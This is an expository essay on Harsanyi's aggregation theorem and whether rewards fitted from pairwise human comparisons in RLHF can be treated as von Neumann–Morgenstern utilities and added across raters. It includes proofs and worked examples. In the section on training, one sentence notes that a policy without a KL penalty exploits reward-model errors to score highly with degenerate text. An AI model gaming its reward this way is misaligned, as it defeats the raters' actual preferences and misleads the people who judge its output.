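# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and rewards learned from comparisons

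## Expected utility, and how rewards are learned from comparisons

John Harsanyi published his aggregation theorem, a result in welfare economics, in 1955. It gives conditions under which a group's ranking must come from a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and economists have long cited it to defend measuring social welfare by adding utilities. Machine learning researchers now cite it too. They ask people which of two language model responses is better, turn the answers into scores, and want a reason to add up different people's scores.

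That argument involves both utilities and rewards. A utility, in Harsanyi's sense, is a number that summarises how a person chooses between gambles. A reward is a score that a computer fits to a record of which responses people picked. Whether rewards can replace utilities depends on what determines the scale of each.

### Preferences over lotteries

Decision theorists start with preferences between lotteries and derive numerical utilities from them. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 3/4 chance of a holiday in Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of one in Amsterdam. A sure outcome is a lottery with a single entry.

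In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern (VNM) showed that a person's preferences over lotteries must satisfy four axioms for one set of numbers to describe all those preferences.

Completeness holds when the person can compare any two lotteries, either preferring one or being indifferent. With two investment portfolios that is easy enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has a harder pair: two more people learn to read, or two more people live to sixty. Someone who has no answer there, not even indifference, breaks the axiom. (If one reads preferences straight off choices, completeness comes for free, because a person who has to pick will pick something.)

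Transitivity means that preferences do not form a cycle. Suppose someone with a ticket to Amsterdam prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok, and Amsterdam to Cardiff. This person will swap the ticket for one to Bangkok, swap that for one to Cardiff, and then pay a little to swap back to Amsterdam, ending up with the original ticket and less money.

Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of them outweighs everything else. If someone ranks Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff, then some gamble between Amsterdam and Cardiff is exactly as good to them as Bangkok for certain. Continuity applies even when one of the outcomes is death. People resist this because no risk of dying seems worth $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

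Independence is the axiom that mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, does not change which one a person prefers. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water. It is the axiom that people most famously break, even though it sounds harmless. The French economist Maurice Allais found the pattern in the early 1950s. One version uses a draw from 100 numbered tickets. People first choose between $2,400 for certain and a draw in which 66 tickets pay $2,400, 33 pay $2,500 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain money. They also choose between a draw in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, with the remaining tickets in each paying nothing. Here many choose the draw that pays $2,500.

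The two choices differ only in what the other 66 tickets pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever option the person takes. By independence, they should make no difference. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $u$ gives the utilities of the other prizes, taking the certain $2,400 implies that $0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500)$, while going for the $2,500 in the other choice implies the reverse, so no utilities can fit both. Many people who have thought about the case still see nothing irrational in choosing this way, so independence is open to dispute as an ideal of rational choice as well as a description of how people choose.

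For a person who does satisfy all four axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that there is a number $u$ for each outcome such that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected number is higher. The expected number, or expected utility, of a lottery $L$ that gives outcome $O_k$ with probability $p_k$ is

$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k\, u(O_k).$$

The converse also holds: anyone who ranks lotteries by such a sum satisfies the axioms. The number $u$ is the person's VNM utility.

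The proof constructs the utilities, as an example with three holidays shows. The worst, Amsterdam, has a utility of 0 and the best, Cardiff, has a utility of 1. By continuity, there is some chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, that the person finds exactly as good as Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 3/4. Now suppose a new lottery offers an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. By independence, the person is indifferent between this lottery and one that replaces Bangkok with the equivalent gamble, which gives a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam. Every lottery over the three cities can be reduced in this way to a single chance of the best outcome. This chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the person wants it to be as large as possible.

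The utility summarizes which gambles the person would accept, so the theorem does not depend on anyone having a quantity of satisfaction in their head and averaging it.

### What the numbers mean

The 0 and the 1 in the construction were arbitrary. With 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok would get 4, which is still three quarters of the way up, and the new numbers would predict the same choices. Each new number is four times the old number plus 1. Multiplying a utility by a positive constant and adding any constant is called a positive affine transformation, and a VNM utility is unique only up to such transformations.

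Temperature behaves the same way. The readings 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. On either scale the upper step is twice the lower one (20 degrees against 10, or 36 against 18). The ratio of two readings, however, depends on the scale, since 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50. Ratios of differences are therefore meaningful on such a scale, but levels are not. For this reason, the forum post *Terminology suggestion* proposes saying "degrees utility" instead of "utils", because "utils" makes utility sound like a substance that can be piled up.

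Differences between numbers are meaningful on a cardinal scale. An ordinal scale gives only the order of the options, so any other numbers in the same order would do as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of the problem with averaging ordinal utilities. One coin flip gives outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another gives outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first flip looks better. Relabeling the top outcome from 5 to 10 keeps the order of the four outcomes the same, but the averages become 3 and 5, and the second flip looks better. Averaging makes sense only when the intervals between the numbers are meaningful, and the usual way to get information about those intervals is to ask about lotteries.

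We also choose the zero and unit separately for each person. Two travellers might rank the three cities alike and both find Bangkok exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. One may love Cardiff, while the other only dislikes it less than the other two cities. They would still make identical choices between lotteries, so we can't use those choices to convert one traveller's units into the other's.

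### From comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method for training language models on human judgments. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow instructions. They then collect preferences between its responses and use them to fit a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score well.

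A rater is a person who compares or scores a model's responses. Raters mostly compare, because a person cannot put a meaningful number on a paragraph of text but can reliably tell which of two is better (Rawat 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). The reward model for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose training method many later developers copied, was trained on about 33,000 prompts. Raters ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, so each ranking gave between 6 pairs (for four responses) and 36 (for nine).

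The usual way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response $i$ has a score $r_i$, and the probability that a rater chooses $i$ over $j$ is

$$\Pr(i \text{ chosen over } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent. A lead of one unit gives 73 percent, two units 88 percent, and three units 95 percent. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) connects the formula to a model of noisy judgment, in which the rater perceives each response's score with a random error and picks the response whose score looks higher. The logistic curve follows if the errors have a Gumbel distribution.

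To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss. For one comparison in which the rater chose response $c$ and rejected response $r$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r),$$

which is near zero when the chosen response is far ahead and grows as it falls behind. Suppose raters compare the same two responses a hundred times and choose the first 73 times. Writing $d$ for the first response's lead, the average loss is $-0.73\log\sigma(d) - 0.27\log\sigma(-d)$. With no lead at all this comes to 0.69. With a lead of 3 it is worse, 0.86, because the 27 contrary choices become very costly. The minimum, about 0.58, is where $\sigma(d)=0.73$, so $d = \log(0.73/0.27)$, or very nearly 1.

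Real datasets rarely look like that. They typically contain only one comparison for any given pair, as *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) notes, and a single comparison has no best fit, because the loss keeps falling as the two scores move further apart. Fitting one network to all the prompts together helps keep the scores from drifting apart without limit, since the score of a response then also depends on how raters judged others like it. Developers also tend to stop after one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. Either way, the size of an improvement in a Bradley–Terry reward is inferred from how often raters choose it, since each individual answer is only ordinal.

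Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, as with a utility. Doubling every score does change the predictions, since a response that was 73 percent likely to win becomes 88 percent likely, so the choice frequencies fix the unit. Raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt's scores can shift by a different constant without changing any prediction. Rawat gives a toy example in which the "prompt" is an engine's mileage and the "responses" are to keep the engine or replace it. At low mileage the rewards are 1.0 for keeping and −0.5 for replacing, and at high mileage they are 0.2 and −0.5. A second set of rewards, 0.24 and −1.26 at low mileage and 0.30 and −0.40 at high, has the same gaps of 1.5 and 0.7 and so predicts the same comparisons. But keeping a low-mileage engine scores higher than keeping a high-mileage one in the first set (1.0 against 0.2)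 and lower in the second (0.24 against 0.30).

### From a reward to a trained model

In the last step the language model is a policy: for each prompt $x$ it gives a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to every possible response $y$, and it answers by sampling one. Developers adjust the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

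Here $D$ is the distribution of prompts and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, normally the one from which this training started. The term after the minus sign is a penalty for drifting away from it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over the new model's own responses of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and it is zero when the two models agree. Without the penalty, the policy would end up exploiting errors in the reward model, with high scores for degenerate text. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. (Some authors, Halpern and colleagues among them, put $1/\beta$ where this formula has $\beta$, so that a larger value means more drift.)

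If training reaches the exact optimum, the new probability of a response is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model produces two responses equally often, and one has a reward one unit higher. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model produces them in the ratio 73 to 27, the same ratio in which raters choose them. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1, so a small gap in reward can greatly change how often the model produces each response.

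The reward term in this objective is an average over randomly sampled responses, so a policy's behaviour on a prompt is a lottery in the sense above. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with scores 0, 1 and 3. A policy that always gives the middle response averages 1. A policy that flips a coin between the worst and the best averages 1.5, so it scores higher, leaving the penalty aside. No rater expressed a view on that coin flip. If the scores were 0, 1 and 1.5, the responses would be in the same order but the coin flip would average only 0.75, so which policy scores higher depends entirely on the intervals between the scores.

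Averaging over prompts also uses the intervals between rewards. The free constant for each prompt does not affect how policies compare, because training does not alter which prompts arrive, so the constant changes every policy's average by the same amount. The unit does matter, because a one-unit gain on a question about medication cancels a one-unit loss on a request for a poem if the two come up equally often. In both averages, the objective treats rewards as if they were VNM utilities.

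Some of the literature makes the step look safer than it is. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), which formalises the VNM theorem in the proof checker Lean, proves that under specified conditions a learned reward model satisfies completeness and transitivity, but any ranking by real numbers satisfies both. The result applies to the ranking produced by the model's scores, and the raters' own preferences over lotteries could still be quite different. Lambert is more guarded, and grants that in theory the VNM theorem justifies constructing reward functions, but lists reasons for doubt, for instance that the way a screen displays the options affects what people pick.

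The discussion so far has treated raters as interchangeable. Developers usually do the same, pooling everyone's comparisons and fitting one reward to them. Pooling combines people's preferences, but not by adding their utilities, and *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows how much the results can differ. In a case of the kind it describes, 70 percent of users value a response one unit more than the alternative, and 30 percent value it ten units less. The average difference in utility is 0.7 − 3, or −2.3, so the response is clearly worse when utilities are added. But users in the majority choose it 73 percent of the time and the others almost never do, so it wins 51 percent of comparisons overall and the pooled fit puts it slightly ahead. If the minority valued it a thousand units less instead of ten, the pooled score would hardly change.

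Aouad and colleagues take the average as the right target and justify it by Harsanyi's theorem. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the technical argument for aggregating preferences in AI alignment usually appeals to the same theorem. Other projects combine scores from several reward models, one for each quality that a developer cares about. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) describes a weighted average of these scores as a common approach. When does Harsanyi's theorem justify adding scores from many raters or many reward models?

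## Harsanyi's theorem: premises, proof and a worked example

Harsanyi's theorem is about a group of people who each rank lotteries, and one further ranking made on behalf of the group. In welfare economics, a social observer, such as a planner or a government, makes this further ranking. For learned rewards, the people are the raters, and the further ranking, called the collective preference, is a ranking of lotteries or model policies that represents all the raters.

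### The four premises

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived the weighted sum from premises that amount to these four:

1. All raters and the collective rank the same lotteries, and they all use the same probabilities.
2. Each rater's preferences over these lotteries satisfy the four VNM axioms.
3. The collective preference satisfies the same four axioms.
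4. Pareto: if every rater is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the collective.

By premises 2 and 3, each rater $i$ has a VNM utility $u_i$ and the collective has a VNM utility $V$. Write $U_i(L)$ for rater $i$'s expected utility from a lottery $L$, and $V(L)$ for the collective's. Then there are constants $w_1,\dots,w_n$ and $b$ such that

$$V(L) = w_1U_1(L) + \dots + w_nU_n(L) + b \qquad \text{for every lottery } L.$$

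The constant $w_i$ is rater $i$'s weight. The constant $b$ shifts every lottery's value by the same amount, so it doesn't affect any comparison.

Premise 4 as stated is Pareto indifference, the weakest of several Pareto conditions. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) notes that Harsanyi used this condition in his main text and suggested a stronger one in a footnote. The stronger condition matters because the premises so far allow weights to be zero or negative.

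Premise 1 is easy to overlook because von Neumann and Morgenstern include the probabilities in the description of each lottery, so nobody can disagree about them. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, compare this with roulette, where everyone knows the odds. At a racetrack, people bet on their own estimates, and the theorem fails unless those estimates happen to match.

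Harsanyi called the theorem's philosophical assumptions "almost trivial" compared with those of his other argument for adding utilities, the impartial observer theorem, in which someone ranks societies without knowing which member they will be. Each premise does look mild on its own, but the theorem also assumes that a collective preference already exists. Harsanyi proved what form that preference must take if it meets premises 3 and 4. He did not construct it from the raters' preferences.

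### Two raters and four responses

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses. Response *a* is long and has no sources, *b* is short and has no sources, *c* is long and has sources, and *d* is short and has sources. Rater 1 cares only about brevity, and rater 2 cares only about sources.

| Response | Rater 1's utility | Rater 2's utility | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* (long, no sources) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
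| *b* (short, no sources) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *c* (long, sources) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *d* (short, sources) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Now compare two coin flips. One gives *a* or *d*, so either both raters get what they want or neither does. The other gives *b* or *c*, so exactly one of them does. Each rater has an expected utility of 1/2 from either flip and is therefore indifferent. By premise 4 the collective must be indifferent as well, and by premise 3 it ranks lotteries by expected $V$. So

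$$\tfrac12 V(a)+\tfrac12 V(d)=\tfrac12 V(b)+\tfrac12 V(c), \qquad\text{or}\qquad V(a)+V(d)=V(b)+V(c).$$

This equation implies that $V$ is a weighted sum. Let $w_1 = V(b)-V(a)$, which is what the collective gains when rater 1 alone gets what they want, and let $w_2 = V(c)-V(a)$. The equation then becomes $V(d)=V(a)+w_1+w_2$, so $V(x)=V(a)+w_1u_1(x)+w_2u_2(x)$ holds for all four responses.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk base their proof on the same pair of coin flips, in which Ann hopes for an apple and Bob for a strawberry. They attribute the addition in the theorem to the rules of probability. Expected utility is a sum over a gamble's possible outcomes. Pareto indifference implies that a chance of pleasing both people together is as good as the same chance of pleasing each of them separately, which turns the sum over outcomes into a sum over people.

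A developer who wants to protect whoever is worse off might set $V$ to the smaller of the two utilities, as in the last column. Then $V(a)+V(d)=1$ but $V(b)+V(c)=0$. The collective therefore prefers the flip between *a* and *d*, with expected value 1/2, to the flip between *b* and *c*, with expected value 0, even though both raters are indifferent between the two flips.

Nobody is worse off when the collective has a preference about something that leaves every rater indifferent, but the minimum rule can also choose an option that both raters like less. Consider a lottery that gives *b* with probability 0.45, *c* with probability 0.45 and *d* with probability 0.10. Each rater's expected utility is 0.55, so both prefer the lottery to the flip between *a* and *d*, which gives them 0.50. The minimum rule scores the lottery at 0.10 and the flip at 0.50, so it picks the flip.

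Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, bounds how far such a rule can be from a weighted sum. Suppose that whenever every rater ranks one lottery at least as high as another, the collective values it at most $\varepsilon$ lower. Nascimento proves that $V$ is then within $\varepsilon/2$ of a weighted sum on every lottery. For the minimum rule in this example, the largest violation is the difference of 1/2 between the two coin flips, so some weighted sum must come within 1/4. That sum is $\tfrac12u_1+\tfrac12u_2-\tfrac14$, which gives −1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4 where the minimum rule gives 0, 0, 0 and 1. It is off by exactly 1/4 on every response, which is a large error because the best and worst responses are only 1 apart on the collective's scale.

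The developer could instead calculate each rater's expected utility first and then take the minimum. Both coin flips then score 1/2, and Pareto indifference holds. But *b* and *c* each score 0, while the flip between them scores 1/2. The collective is therefore indifferent between *b* and *c* but strictly prefers the flip to either one, which violates independence. This version of the minimum rule satisfies premise 4 but not premise 3.

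### The general proof

In *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, Coulhon and Mongin (1989) prove the theorem for any number of raters and outcomes in four steps.

Start by mapping each lottery $L$ to the list of the raters' expected utilities, $U(L)=(U_1(L),\dots,U_n(L))$. Call the set of all such lists $K$. In the example above, $K$ is a square whose corners are the four responses. If someone mixes two lotteries, taking $L$ with probability $p$ and $M$ otherwise, every rater's expected utility mixes in the same proportion:

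$$U(pL+(1-p)M)=p\,U(L)+(1-p)\,U(M).$$

So $K$ is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. This step needs premise 2. It also needs premise 1, because $p$ has to be the same for every rater.

If two lotteries have the same list, every rater is indifferent between them, so by Pareto indifference the collective must give them the same value. The collective's value for a lottery therefore depends only on the list, and there is a function $F$ on $K$ with $V(L)=F(U(L))$. In the example, both coin flips have the list (1/2, 1/2), the centre of the square, so $F$ gives them the same value, while the minimum rule would give them different values.

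The third step is to show that $F$ preserves mixtures. Take two points of $K$, say $x=U(L)$ and $y=U(M)$. The mixture of $L$ and $M$ lands at $px+(1-p)y$. By premise 3 the collective values it at $pV(L)+(1-p)V(M)$. Hence

$$F(px+(1-p)y)=p\,F(x)+(1-p)\,F(y).$$

It remains to show that a function with this property on a convex set is affine, meaning a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. Let $x_0$ be a point in the interior of $K$, and define $G(z)=F(x_0+z)-F(x_0)$. Then $G(0)=0$, and mixing $z$ with 0 gives $G(tz)=t\,G(z)$ for any $t$ between 0 and 1. If $x_0+z$ lies outside $K$, we can therefore define $G(z)$ by shrinking $z$ until it fits, applying $G$, and scaling the result back up. Mixing $z$ and $z'$ half and half gives $G(\tfrac12z+\tfrac12z')=\tfrac12G(z)+\tfrac12G(z')$, and doubling both sides gives $G(z+z')=G(z)+G(z')$. Since $G$ preserves scaling and addition, it is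 linear, so $G(z)=\sum_i w_iz_i$. Substituting $z=x-x_0$ and collecting the constant terms into $b$ gives $F(x)=\sum_i w_ix_i+b$, which completes the proof.

Sometimes $K$ is flat. For example, if two raters have identical utilities, every list lies on the diagonal of the square. The argument still applies within the flat piece, but many sets of weights then give the same $V$.

The theorem has a short proof and is not in doubt, but earlier arguments for it needed repair. According to Coulhon and Mongin, Harsanyi's 1955 argument was imprecise, and his 1977 version contains a mistake in the last step, where his treatment of negative multiples works only after the shift to an interior point. One philosopher published a supposed counterexample in 1983. Fishburn's *On Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1984) gave a fully general proof, but it used a lengthy induction.

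### When Pareto indifference rules nothing out

*Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) gives a shorter proof for finitely many outcomes, adapted from earlier work. Each utility is written as a vector with one entry per outcome. Suppose that the collective's vector $V$ is not a linear combination of the raters' vectors and the constant vector (1, 1, …, 1). Then part of $V$ is perpendicular to all of them. If we start from the lottery that gives every outcome the same probability and move the probabilities slightly in that direction, they still add up to 1, because the direction is perpendicular to the constant vector. Every rater's expected utility also stays the same, because the direction is perpendicular to each rater's vector, but the collective's goes up, which contradicts Pareto indifference.

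In the four-response example, the only such direction is (1, −1, −1, 1), which moves probability from *b* and *c* to *a* and *d*. Pareto indifference therefore requires only that $V(a)+V(d)=V(b)+V(c)$.

The raters' utilities are affinely independent if no rater's utility is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. With $k$ outcomes and $n$ such raters, the raters' vectors and the constant vector span $n+1$ of the $k$ dimensions, so the premise places $k-n-1$ constraints on $V$. With two raters, there is one constraint for four outcomes and none for three.

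Deleting response *d* shows this directly. Rater 1's expected utility is then the probability of *b*, and rater 2's is the probability of *c*. If both raters are indifferent between two lotteries, the lotteries give *b* the same probability and *c* the same probability, and hence *a* too, so they are the same lottery. Premise 4 now covers only comparisons of a lottery with itself, and any collective preference satisfies it. Suppose the collective gives *a*, *b* and *c* the values 5, 1 and −3, so that the response neither rater wants ranks first. These values are still a weighted sum, $V = 5 - 4u_1 - 8u_2$, though both weights are negative. The minimum rule also satisfies premise 4 without *d*. It gives all three responses a value of 0, which is a weighted sum with both weights equal to zero.

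This matters for any argument that applies the theorem to learned rewards. InstructGPT's raters ranked at most nine responses to a prompt. If those nine are the only outcomes, eight raters with affinely independent utilities are enough to make every possible $V$ a weighted sum of their utilities. The fact that $V$ is a weighted sum is then uninformative, and only the signs of the weights can distinguish a collective that respects the raters from one that ignores or opposes them.

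### The signs of the weights

Hänni notes that $V=-(u_1+\dots+u_n)$ satisfies Pareto indifference. A collective that tries to frustrate everyone is still indifferent whenever they all are. Excluding this $V$ requires a stronger version of premise 4. In *A note on affine aggregation*, De Meyer and Mongin (1995) worked out what each version implies. Pivato sets out the main cases on a single page in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*.

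| Version of premise 4 | What it requires of the collective | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | Be indifferent when every rater is | Any sign |
| Semistrong Pareto | Rank *L* at least as high as *M* when every rater does | Can all be zero or positive |
| Strong Pareto | Satisfy Pareto indifference, and prefer *L* when some rater prefers it and none disprefers it | Can all be positive |
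| Weak Pareto, if all raters strictly agree about at least one pair | Prefer *L* when every rater strictly prefers it | Can all be zero or positive, and not all zero |

In the example, rater 1 prefers *b* to *a* and rater 2 is indifferent, so strong Pareto requires $V(b)>V(a)$. The weight $w_1$ equals $V(b)-V(a)$, so it is positive.

Weak Pareto needs the extra clause about agreement. Suppose one rater wants short responses and the other wants long ones, with exactly opposite utilities. No lottery is better than another for both raters, so weak Pareto never applies. A collective preference that depends only on sources, which matter to neither rater, would therefore satisfy it, but $V$ would not be a weighted sum of the raters' utilities. Adding Pareto indifference makes $V a weighted sum again, but some weights may have to be negative. For example, if one rater is indifferent to everything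 and the collective preference is the opposite of the other rater's, both conditions hold, but the other rater's weight must be negative. De Meyer and Mongin give abstract versions of both cases.

For the first three rows of the table, the converse also holds. Any $V$ with all weights positive satisfies strong Pareto, whether the weights are equal or one rater's weight is a million times another's. The four premises therefore do not determine which positive weights to use.

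### When the weights are unique

If two raters have the same utility $u$ and $V=u$, the weights could be 1/2 and 1/2, 1 and 0, or 2 and −1. Strong Pareto guarantees only that some set of positive weights exists. De Meyer and Mongin later proved that this guarantee holds even in cases like this one, some of which Coulhon and Mongin had believed were exceptions.

Fishburn showed that the weights are unique if and only if, for each rater, there is a pair of lotteries between which only that rater has a preference. Coulhon and Mongin proved that this condition is equivalent to affine independence. It holds in the four-response example because only rater 1 has a preference between *a* and *b*, and only rater 2 has one between *a* and *c*. It fails whenever there are at least as many raters as outcomes, so the weights are never unique when raters outnumber the responses they compare.

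Even when the weights are unique for given utilities, they depend on the arbitrary unit chosen for each rater's utility. Multiplying rater 1's utility by ten divides $w_1$ by ten, so a weight of 2 for one rater and 1 for another does not by itself mean that the first counts for more.

Everyone's weights may also change if a rater changes their mind or a new one joins, because Harsanyi's theorem covers only one fixed list of utilities and one fixed $V$. Coulhon and Mongin therefore proved a second theorem, about a rule that takes any list of VNM utilities and returns a collective one. They replaced Pareto indifference with a stronger condition, that the collective utility of a lottery depends only on the numbers the raters give it, whichever utility functions those numbers come from. A single set of weights then works for every list, and the weights are equal if the rule also ignores which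 rater is which.

*A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, by d'Aspremont and Mongin, stays closer to Harsanyi. It holds the raters' preferences fixed and varies only the utility functions that represent them. The theorem again yields weights that do not depend on the choice of functions. Because the weights stay fixed, multiplying rater 1's utility by ten can change the collective ranking even though no rater's preferences have changed. Anyone who adopts such a rule needs a further reason for preferring one scale to another.

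### From welfare economics to AI

Writers on AI took up the theorem years before developers trained language models on comparisons. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, which was on the forum LessWrong by January 2013, discusses coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The post argues that such an AI would have to maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, because any other objective could lead it to a choice that is worse for everyone. The minimum rule makes such a choice when it prefers the flip between *a* and *d* to the 45–45–10 lottery.

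The post assumes weak Pareto and one pair of options, $C$ and $D$, such that everyone prefers $C$ to $D$, and it derives Pareto indifference from these assumptions. Suppose everyone is indifferent between $A$ and $B$. Then everyone prefers $A$ mixed with a small chance of $C$ to $B$ mixed with the same chance of $D$, so by weak Pareto the AI does too. This holds however small the chance is, so by continuity the AI cannot strictly prefer $B$ to $A$. Swapping $A$ and $B$ shows that it cannot strictly prefer $A$ to $B$ either.

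Some comments dispute the premises. One commenter pointed out that the post tacitly assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences, and the author added this to the text. Another imagined two agents, one who wants 90 percent of the universe turned into paperclips and one who wants the same for staples. If they fight, each has a 30 percent chance of winning. An AI that leaves neither agent worse off in expectation than fighting would cannot choose paperclips or staples outright, since the other agent would get nothing. It has to toss a coin and prefer the toss to either sure outcome. No VNM utility can represent that preference, so someone who wants this guarantee has to reject premise 3. The author replied that an AI need not protect agents who are that unwilling to compromise. That view is reasonable, but it is a moral judgment and does not follow from the theorem.

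Hänni also lists an AI acting for many humans among the possible applications, while warning that for quite a few entries on the list it is unclear how the theorem applies, or whether it does. For a system that learns rewards from raters, the four premises become four questions:

1. Do the raters and the training objective rank the same lotteries over the same outcomes, and do the raters agree on how likely each outcome is?
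2. Does each rater have preferences over lotteries of responses that satisfy the VNM axioms, and is the reward learned from that rater a VNM utility for those preferences?
3. Does the training objective, with every penalty and adjustment included, rank policies by the expected value of a single number for each outcome?
4. Is the objective indifferent between two policies whenever every rater is, and does it prefer one policy to another whenever some rater does and no rater disagrees?

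## Checking whether a Bradley–Terry reward is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility

Harsanyi's theorem concerns sums of VNM utilities, so using it to justify adding raters' rewards requires each reward to be a VNM utility. In the simplest case, one rater compares the same few responses so many times that the choice frequencies determine the reward exactly.

### One rater and three responses

Suppose a user asks for the dose of a medicine. Response *p* gives the wrong dose, *q* gives the right dose in clumsy prose, and *s* gives the right dose and reads well. The rater picks *q* over *p* 73 percent of the time, *s* over *q* 73 percent of the time, and *s* over *p* 88 percent of the time. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for *p*, *q* and *s* fit these frequencies. A model that always gives *q* has an average reward of 1, and so does a model that flips a coin between *p* and *s*. Leaving the penalty aside,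 the training objective scores the two models equally.

The rater may prefer the first model. Suppose the rater's VNM utilities for *p*, *q* and *s* are 0, 0.9 and 1. The first model then has an expected utility of 0.9 and the second 0.5. This rater would give up *q* for a gamble between *p* and *s* only if the chance of *s* were above 90 percent, because better prose is not worth much risk of a wrong dose.

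One person can produce both sets of numbers because the rater's two kinds of choices have different causes. The rater misses the wrong dose 27 times in 100 because a wrong number is easy to overlook, and picks the clumsy response over the polished one 27 times in 100 because the difference is slight and their taste varies from day to day. Since the frequencies are equal, the three responses are equally spaced on the reward scale, although one step is a medical error and the other is a matter of style. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* gives a starker example. Raters will almost always reject both an obvious spelling error and dangerous medical advice, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives the two corrections the same importance.

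Rewards and VNM utilities are both cardinal. The intervals between rewards depend on how consistently a rater makes the same choice between sure responses, whereas VNM intervals depend on which gambles the rater would accept. Treating the two as one scale with different zeros and units therefore requires a further assumption.

### The assumption that makes the scales coincide

Write $U(L)$ for the rater's expected utility from a lottery $L$. The assumption is that for any two lotteries $L$ and $M$,

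$$\Pr(\text{the rater picks } L \text{ over } M)=\sigma\big(k\,[U(L)-U(M)]\big),$$

where the positive constant $k$ measures how consistently the rater picks the better option. In words, the noise in the rater's choices acts on differences in expected utility, and it acts on lotteries in the same way as on sure responses. For two sure responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula with $r_i = k\,u_i$ plus a constant. The reward is then a positive affine transformation of the rater's VNM utility, which is what premise 2 needs.

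The assumption implies a simple test. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for *p*, *q* and *s*, the utility of *q* must be halfway between the other two, so *q* has the same expected utility as a coin flip between *p* and *s*. A rater offered *q* for certain or the coin flip should therefore pick each half the time. If they pick *q* 90 times in 100, the reward is not their VNM utility. If someone with utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1 satisfied the assumption, the original comparisons would have come out differently. With $k=2$, they would still pick *s* over *p* 88 percent of the time, but they would pick *q* over *p* 86 percent of the time and *s* over *q* only 55 percent.

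Some economists make this assumption explicitly. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, estimate an investor's utility by adding a Gumbel error to the expected utility of each lottery, which gives the formula above. Their data are choices between lotteries, so the assumption can be tested against them. They need an error term because people who face the same risky choice twice choose the same option only about 75 to 85 percent of the time.

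Others think the assumption is a poor model of noise. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, point out that if every lottery gets its own independent error, the preference a person acts on at any given moment violates independence with probability one. Offered a 60 percent chance of *s* or a 50 percent chance of *s*, with *p* otherwise, the rater above would also, oddly, take the worse lottery 45 percent of the time. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) adds that, under two standard families of utility functions for money, the model predicts that, for some choices, a more risk-averse person will take the risky option more often than a less risk-averse one.

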